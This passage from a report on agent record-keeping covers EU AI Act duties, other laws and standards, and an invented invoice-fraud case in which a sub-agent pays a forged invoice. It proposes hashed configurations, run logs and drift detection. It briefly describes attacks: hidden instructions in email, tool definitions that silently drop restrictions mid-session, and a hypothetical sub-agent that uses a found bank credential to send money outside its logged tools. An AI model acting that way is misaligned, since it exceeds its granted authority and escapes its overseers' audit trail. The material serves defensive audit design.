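### Adding the payment tool

Giving the invoice agent its bank-payment tool at 13:00 is the most dangerous change of the day. It is probably not a substantial modification under the EU test, because the agent isn't a high-risk system. Paying suppliers is not in any of the eight high-risk areas, and the new tool doesn't move the agent into one, so the change creates no new duty under the high-risk rules.

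The result could be different if a city council used the same software for benefit claims. Deciding whether people qualify for essential public benefits is a high-risk use. Suppose the agent checks each claim and drafts a payment, which a council officer then sends, until an administrator adds the same payment tool. Once the high-risk rules apply, the council would have to consider three questions:

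1. **Did the provider plan for the tool?** The technical documentation can describe changes decided in advance and the measures that keep the system compliant. If it covers the payment tool and its limit, adding the tool is not a substantial modification.
2. **Does the tool affect compliance?** The Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. The officer no longer sees payments of up to €1,000, so the answer is probably yes.
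3. **Does the tool change the system's purpose?** If the provider's instructions describe software that prepares payments for an officer, sending them automatically is arguably a new purpose.

If the provider had not planned for the tool and the answer to either of the other questions was yes, the council would probably become the provider of the modified system, with its own duty to document and assess it. The original provider would have to help. Under the Omnibus, this includes handing over technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failure modes, and giving the council access for testing.

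A supplier of ordinary office software can avoid the duty to help by clearly stating that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. But under the draft guidelines, a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service does not help if the supplier's marketing promotes those uses.

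The Act's test is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent's authority has grown. The same tool with the same limit could make the council a provider without requiring the invoice company to file anything. A company that wants to control its agent's spending has to use a stricter rule of its own.

### Other laws and the EU code of practice

Developers of general-purpose models can use a voluntary EU code of practice to show how they comply with the AI Act, though following it does not create a legal presumption of compliance. For the most capable models, the code also requires developers to document their own organisation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must assign four responsibilities (risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and describe them in their safety frameworks.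 An investigator could use these descriptions to find out who was responsible for a risk at the model's developer, but not who approved a customer's payment tool.

Gertler and colleagues compare the EU Act with laws in California, Colorado and South Korea, and stress that these do not impose equivalent duties on every agent. The laws also differ in who can read the records.

| Rule | Unit | Who keeps the record | Who can see it |
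|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | General-purpose model and its developer's risk management | Developers that sign the code | Mainly the AI Office; companies that build on the model get some information |
| California SB 53 | Frontier model, and each critical safety incident | Developers of frontier models | The public can read safety frameworks and model reports; incident reports go to the state's emergency office |
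| Colorado SB 26-189 | Automated technology that materially influences consequential decisions | The technology's developer | Companies that deploy the technology |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | High-impact AI system | Businesses that supply or use the system | The science ministry, which can request documents |

California's law requires the most public disclosure, but only about the model and its developer. Colorado's unit of record is closer to a deployment because it depends on what the technology helps to decide, such as whether someone gets a job. Neither law would normally require the invoice company to document its agent. The company still has duties under accounting and data protection law, which apply whether a person or an agent sends the money.

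Regulators have started to ask about particular incidents as well as documents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Records of runs would probably help answer such questions more than model documentation would, because the incidents at both companies involved agents' actions during tests.

### NIST and Singapore

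Official standards for agents are less advanced than the laws. NIST's project on agent identity, which uses the individual agent as its unit, is still at the comment stage and has not yet produced a finished format for company records.

Singapore's 2026 framework for agentic AI, from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, is voluntary guidance, so nobody can penalise a company just for ignoring it. It advises organisations to assess and limit risks before deployment, make people accountable, use technical controls, and help users act responsibly. The natural unit of record is the deployment, because the risks depend on the tools and data an organisation gives its agent. This approach suits the invoice company better than the EU's list of high-risk areas.

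### When only the harness changes

Gertler and colleagues argue that none of these laws provides a common way to apply its duties when the harness changes but the model doesn't, such as when a provider gives its agent a new memory system or an administrator turns off an approval rule. Two providers could both comply with the documentation rules but describe their harnesses so differently that an authority couldn't compare them.

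There is a good case that existing duties already cover such changes, because the Act's definition of an AI system is broad enough to include the software around a model. *EU AI Act FAQ*, an online summary, quotes the view that the Act's definitions "are sufficient to cover AI agents". The Omnibus also lists agentic AI among its codes for the bodies that certify high-risk systems.

The duties extend to many parts of the harness. Technical documentation must cover software versions, connections to other systems and planned changes, and the logs must help identify substantial modifications. A company that supplies a model, tool or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access the company will give. The Omnibus added fines for companies that break this rule.

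This case is convincing for a high-risk agent whose provider controls the whole harness. If the provider removes an approval step and doesn't update the documentation, it can't defend itself by saying the model hasn't changed. Gertler and colleagues accept that system-level duties continue to apply. They object mainly to the lack of a shared format, which would matter most to an authority examining many agents.

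The case for documenting each system separately is weaker when several systems work together. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system estimates the risk of surgery and another uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm about a patient. The first provider releases a planned update that makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients. This probably isn't a substantial modification, but the alarm system now receives estimates that differ from those it was tested with. It may miss patients who are getting worse, although nobody has changed it. Each provider's documentation could accurately describe its own system and still omit this problem.

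Agents can also take on tasks that nobody assigned. A general office assistant with access to personnel files might start ranking job applicants while dealing with a manager's emails. The Act makes a company responsible as a provider if it changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one, but here the company did not decide to make that change. Schnurr concludes that the rule fits these cases poorly and that companies may need further guidance. The Act also exempts suppliers of free, open-source tools from the requirement for a written agreement, so a provider that uses an open-source harness may have to document it without the supplier's help.

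*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) takes the stricter view that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. It recommends that providers start with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. For the council's benefits agent, that inventory would include the bank connection and the claimants. The provider would still need dated change entries to tell whether a change in the agent's behaviour came from a planned update or something outside the original assessment.

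## One failure traced through every record

The duties in laws and standards produce separate records, and after a serious failure someone has to read them together. The invented case below uses the same invoice company as before, with a new timetable and a higher payment limit.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 11:40 | The main agent starts a run with model version 2 and harness release 4 |
| 12:00 | The provider updates the model to version 3 |
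| 14:00 | An administrator adds a bank-payment tool with the finance director's approval; payments up to €50,000 are automatic |
| 14:50 | The main agent starts a sub-agent to clear one supplier's invoices |
| 14:58 | The sub-agent reads a forged invoice with a genuine order number and a new bank account, and finds the order in the ledger |
| 15:00 | The sub-agent pays €48,000 to the fraudster |

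A week later the real supplier asks for its money, and the company calls in an outside auditor.

### What each record can answer

Suppose the auditor receives every entry of one kind of record and nothing else, and the company and its suppliers have kept that record as its designers intended. "Answered" means the auditor needs no other record. "Partly" means the record contains part of the answer. The permission record here is the World Economic Forum's authorisation profile, and the bill of materials is a static list in Chu's format.

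| Record | What acted? | With what authority? | After what changes? | In what sequence? | Has it happened before? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Not at all | Not at all | Partly | Not at all | Not at all |
| System card | Not at all | Not at all | Partly | Not at all | Partly |
| Harness record | Partly | Answered | Answered | Not at all | Not at all |
| Bill of materials | Partly | Partly | Partly | Not at all | Not at all |
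| Permission record | Partly | Answered | Partly | Not at all | Partly |
| Run log | Partly | Partly | Partly | Answered | Partly |
| Instance identifier | Answered | Not at all | Partly | Not at all | Partly |
| Incident entry | Partly | Partly | Not at all | Partly | Partly |

Only 5 of the 40 verdicts are "answered", and none are in the last column. The run log helps with every question but answers only one. Several verdicts are open to dispute.

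The harness record and the bill of materials give the model version and harness release, but they can't show which agent acted because the main agent and the sub-agent shared both. The permission record treats the two agents as one system. The run log shows which agent made the payment, but the logging standard lets a harness omit which model responded. The instance identifier shows what acted only if the harness attached it to the payment and its first half points to an exact model and harness release. An incident entry usually names the model and the product but doesn't give a release number.

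**With what authority.** The agent paid the fraudster using a permission from the finance director, who had approved automatic payments of up to €50,000 to any payee. The bill of materials lists that permission but not who granted it. The run log shows that nobody approved this particular payment, but it doesn't show who set the limit. An incident entry may mention the agent's access in its description.

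**After what changes.** The harness record does well here partly by luck. Its format requires change entries only during a run, and a run was in progress at both noon and two o'clock. The two cards get "partly" because they are the only records that describe how version 3 differs from version 2, but they can't show when the company switched. Successive bills of materials would reveal the new tool but not who asked for it, and the run log doesn't show who asked either. The company might have left the model update out of the permission record on the grounds that the agent's mandate was unchanged. The first half of the identifier changes with the model but not with the tool.

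The run log records the order of events even with default settings, which leave out message text. An incident entry can summarize the main events.

An incident database can show that a similar fraud has happened before, but not that none has. The system card covers related weaknesses, such as how often the model follows instructions hidden in an email. The sub-agent's identifier is ten minutes old and has no history, so it helps only through its link to the whole system's incidents. The run logs and the permission record cover earlier cases only at this company. A bill of materials can identify other systems with the same tool, but it doesn't show whether the tool caused trouble there.

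Li and colleagues wrote six questions about how a risk enters an agent, develops, persists, spreads, triggers an action and causes harm, then graded each type of record on how well it helped answer them. Bills of materials gave partial help with the first question and none with the rest. Ordinary logs gave partial help with three, and traces gave partial help with all six. The researchers' own format, Agent-BOM, got full marks on every question, but this is weaker evidence because they chose the questions. The questions don't cover who granted a permission or whether the failure has happened before, so the finance director would still have to find those out even with a record that scored well.

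### Building a joined record

The pieces needed for the first four questions all exist, but in different files. The company can connect them as follows:

1. **Write the configuration in a fixed order.** The file lists the model, harness release, settings, instructions, tool definitions and permissions, always in the same order and number format.
2. **Hash it.** The common SHA-256 method gives a 32-byte hash.
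3. **Store each distinct configuration once**, under its hash.
4. **Stamp every run** with a run identifier, the hash and the instance identifier.
5. **Add an entry at each material change**, with the old and new hashes, the time, the requester and the authorisation.
6. **Link each child run to its parent.**
7. **Cite run identifiers in incident reports.**

The first step is easy to get wrong. If one program writes the payment limit as "50000" and another writes "50000.0", or they list the same two tools in a different order, the hashes won't match even though the configuration is the same. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) avoids this by using a data format with strict rules for numbers and ordering. It advises against the more common JSON format because programs can write the same content in several ways.

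The company also has to decide what to leave out of the hash. Timestamps would make every hash unique, and so would the agent's memory if the agent saves a note after each invoice. It is better to hash the memory separately and put both hashes in the run's record.

Leaving too much out of a record is just as bad. *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026), a study of communication between agents, rebuilt its old prompts and got the same hashes as before. But it hadn't archived the exact source code for every run, so the matching hashes didn't fully specify what had run.

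For the forged invoice, the joined record would contain these entries, with the hashes shortened:

| Time | Entry | Run | Instance | Configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:40 | Run starts | R-310 | 0417 | 7c1e |
| 12:00 | Model changes from version 2 to 3; requested by the provider; no authorisation from the company | R-310 | 0417 | 7c1e to 4b90 |
| 14:00 | Bank-payment tool added; requested by the administrator; authorised by the finance director | R-310 | 0417 | 4b90 to d25f |
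| 14:50 | Run starts; parent is R-310 | R-327 | 0418 | e8a3 |

The sub-agent has its own hash because its instructions differ from the main agent's. The incident report cites R-327. From there the auditor can open configuration e8a3 to see the model, tools and permissions, and read the log of R-327 to find the forged email. The auditor can also follow the parent link to R-310 and its two changes. The auditor can then answer the first four questions without guessing which files belong together.

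The links also cut down on searching. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in synthetic logs and compared a plain text search with a search of structured fields. When they looked for the delegation behind a destructive action, the text search returned all 13 delegations in the log, while the structured search followed a link to the only relevant one. The researchers wrote both the failures and the queries, so the gain would probably be smaller in real investigations.

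The company controls this record and could rewrite it after a dispute. Including the hash of the previous entry in each new one partly addresses this, because altering an old entry then breaks the chain. In tests on a log of 10,000 events, Bindschaedler and colleagues found that a chain exposed edits and deletions at nine of ten positions. It missed those at the last entry because no later entry contained its hash. Sealing the entries in batches fixed that. Neither method could detect a company that kept two complete versions of its log and showed a different one to each party. Detecting that requires someone outside the company to hold a copy of the hashes. Bindschaedler and colleagues published theirs on a public blockchain, at an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events.

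### The cost

Suppose the company has 10,000 runs a day and each configuration takes up 40 KB. Saving a full copy with every run would take

10,000 × 40 KB = 400 MB a day.

If those runs used only 50 distinct configurations, storing each one once would take

50 × 40 KB = 2 MB,

plus 10,000 × 32 bytes = 320 KB for the hashes. The total is 2.32 MB, or about 170 times less. The identifiers and change entries add a little more.

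The join leaves 50 configurations, few enough for a person to review, instead of 10,000 copies, and it shows at once which runs shared a setup. This is a better argument for the join than the saving in disk space, since even 400 MB a day is cheap to store. The advantage disappears if the company includes the agent's memory in the same hash, because every run could then have a new configuration, which would bring storage back to 400 MB a day.

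Run logs need additional storage, and they are far larger than the configurations. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that 60,000 runs of coding agents used 25.58 billion tokens, or about 426,000 each. At roughly four bytes per token, 10,000 such runs a day would produce 17 GB of text daily. Processing an invoice should take far fewer tokens than repairing software, but the logs would still be much larger than the configurations.

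A log without the text is smaller. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives an illustrative figure of 512 bytes per event, so a run with 1,000 recorded events would need about half a megabyte, and 10,000 such runs would need about 5 GB.

Staff time may cost more than storage, because someone has to review the changes. *SchemaCaps* (2026) examines updates to tools that agents already use. Requiring approval for every change to a tool's definition would have led to 2,004 requests, 807 of them for new wording in a title or description. Ignoring the wording would have cut that to 1,197, but descriptions can contain malicious instructions. The company could record every change and ask a person to approve only those that affect payments or confidential data, though it would then have to rely on software to sort the wording changes.

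### Models that change under the same name

A configuration's hash covers a hosted model's name but not its weights, so the hash stays the same if the provider changes the model without renaming it.

*Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) contrasts "gpt-4o", which the provider can point to a newer version at any time, with "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", which should stay fixed. The company should request the dated name. It should also save the name the provider reports with each reply, as the auditing tool in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) does. In the invented case, if the company had requested only the undated name, it would have no entry at noon, and configuration 7c1e would appear to run until two o'clock.

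Fixed names can be unreliable too. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 hosted models from ten providers for more than four months. Every hour they sent each model the letter "x" and asked for a one-token reply, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. A lasting shift in those probabilities suggests something has changed.

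The researchers found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability. The rate varied by provider, from none in OpenAI's 19 monitored models to about two per model per year at Fireworks. When the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, two said they couldn't share details and two didn't reply.

Chauvin and colleagues could not confirm the changes, and the method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. But hourly checks cost only about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, and the invoice company could run them itself and log any shift as a possible material change. The main obstacle is that only 23% of the hosted models that responded on one large marketplace supplied the necessary probabilities.

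### Tools on other companies' servers

Remote tools are a bigger gap, because their version numbers are often unreliable too. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the entire public registry of Model Context Protocol tool servers. None of its 72,606 version records contains tool definitions. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 40.6% had changed what they advertised while keeping the same identifiers. Many of those changes may be harmless rewording. More worryingly, 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same name.

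Hashing the definition that each server sends is worthwhile because much of the software that connects agents to tools doesn't check for changes. In one test in *SchemaCaps*, a file-reading tool dropped its restriction to a safe folder and gained an input for an outside web address in the middle of a session, while its name and description stayed the same. The protocol's standard Python and TypeScript software kept sending calls to it. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) traces the problem to the protocol, which treats a user's consent as consent to the tool's name, even if the tool's definition later changes.

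A public log of tool definitions would let companies compare the definitions they received with those other companies received. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) suggests such a log, but only as future work. The log would not reveal a change to a tool's code if its definition stayed the same.

To catch that, *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the tool's behaviour. The method saves the tool's answers to a set of test inputs when the company approves it, then repeats some of the inputs later and compares the answers. Over eleven weeks, 7 of 59 real tools began to give different answers even though their version numbers were fixed. In another test, the researchers replaced ten tools with altered copies. With 32 random test inputs and an exact comparison, the method wrongly accepted the copy in 0.6% of checks on eight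 of the tools. It accepted the copies of the other two every time, because none of the saved inputs triggered the altered behaviour.

This could work well for the ledger tool, which only looks things up. The bank-payment tool is harder to test because a realistic test input sends money. The company would need a test account at the bank, and the tool might behave differently there.

### Parties with separate identifiers

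The invoice company files the payment under R-327. The bank has a transfer number, the model provider has its own number for each request, and the supplier has only an unpaid invoice, so none of them would recognise "R-327" in an incident report.

The simplest fix is for the harness to save the other party's reference whenever it makes a call. If the log of R-327 contains the bank's transfer number, the bank can find the payment without adopting the company's identifiers. The company should also request outside records quickly. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic normally stored inputs and outputs for 30 days, so if a fraud was discovered after two months, there might be nothing left to match.

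If the sub-agent belonged to an outside bookkeeping firm, each company could have a complete record of its own agent and still disagree about what the invoice company had asked for. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose that the second agent's record include the hash of the request in the first agent's log and a signed statement of the authority the second agent received. Both companies would have to use compatible software, and the hash proves nothing unless the first company discloses the original request.

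Configuration hashes are also useless for finding similar cases elsewhere. Another company might run the same model, harness and payment tool with one different word in its instructions, and its hash would look nothing like e8a3. An incident report should therefore list the model version, harness release and hash of each tool's definition separately, along with the run identifier, so that other companies can search for the parts they share. The joined record can't answer the fifth question more fully than this, and even this depends on those companies filing reports too.

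A payment can also bypass the record. If the sub-agent had found the bank credential and sent the money with its own script, a harness that logs only calls to its own tools would have no entry for the transfer. Comparing the log with the bank statement would reveal the missing entry, but verifying the log's hash chain would not.

### Equal hashes and different behaviour

Suppose the auditor restores configuration e8a3 and gives the agent the forged invoice again, and the agent refuses to pay. Agents with the same configuration often behave differently, so the refusal would not by itself show that something was missing from the record.

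In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models on 19 office tasks, ten times each. Across repeated runs, the order of an agent's tool calls scored 0.87 for similarity, where 1 means identical, while the details it entered scored only 0.69. Yagubyan found that differences in the details had little effect on success because many were trivial, such as the wording of a search. For a payment tool, the details are the amount and the account number, so the same variation could be expensive.

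Setting a model's temperature to zero doesn't solve this, although it should make the model always choose the most probable next token. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web development agents, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one run at temperature zero and failed in another. Bjarnason and colleagues also found that scores varied at that setting, and attribute this to causes such as rounding in the computer's arithmetic and the way providers process many requests together. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and these small early differences led to different solutions.

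One rerun is therefore weak evidence either way. If the agent would pay this invoice in 10% of runs, the chance of seeing no payment would be about 35% in ten reruns (0.9¹⁰) and about 4% in thirty. Even with thirty reruns, the auditor could only estimate how likely the payment was under configuration e8a3, and would still need the log of R-327 to establish that the sub-agent made it.
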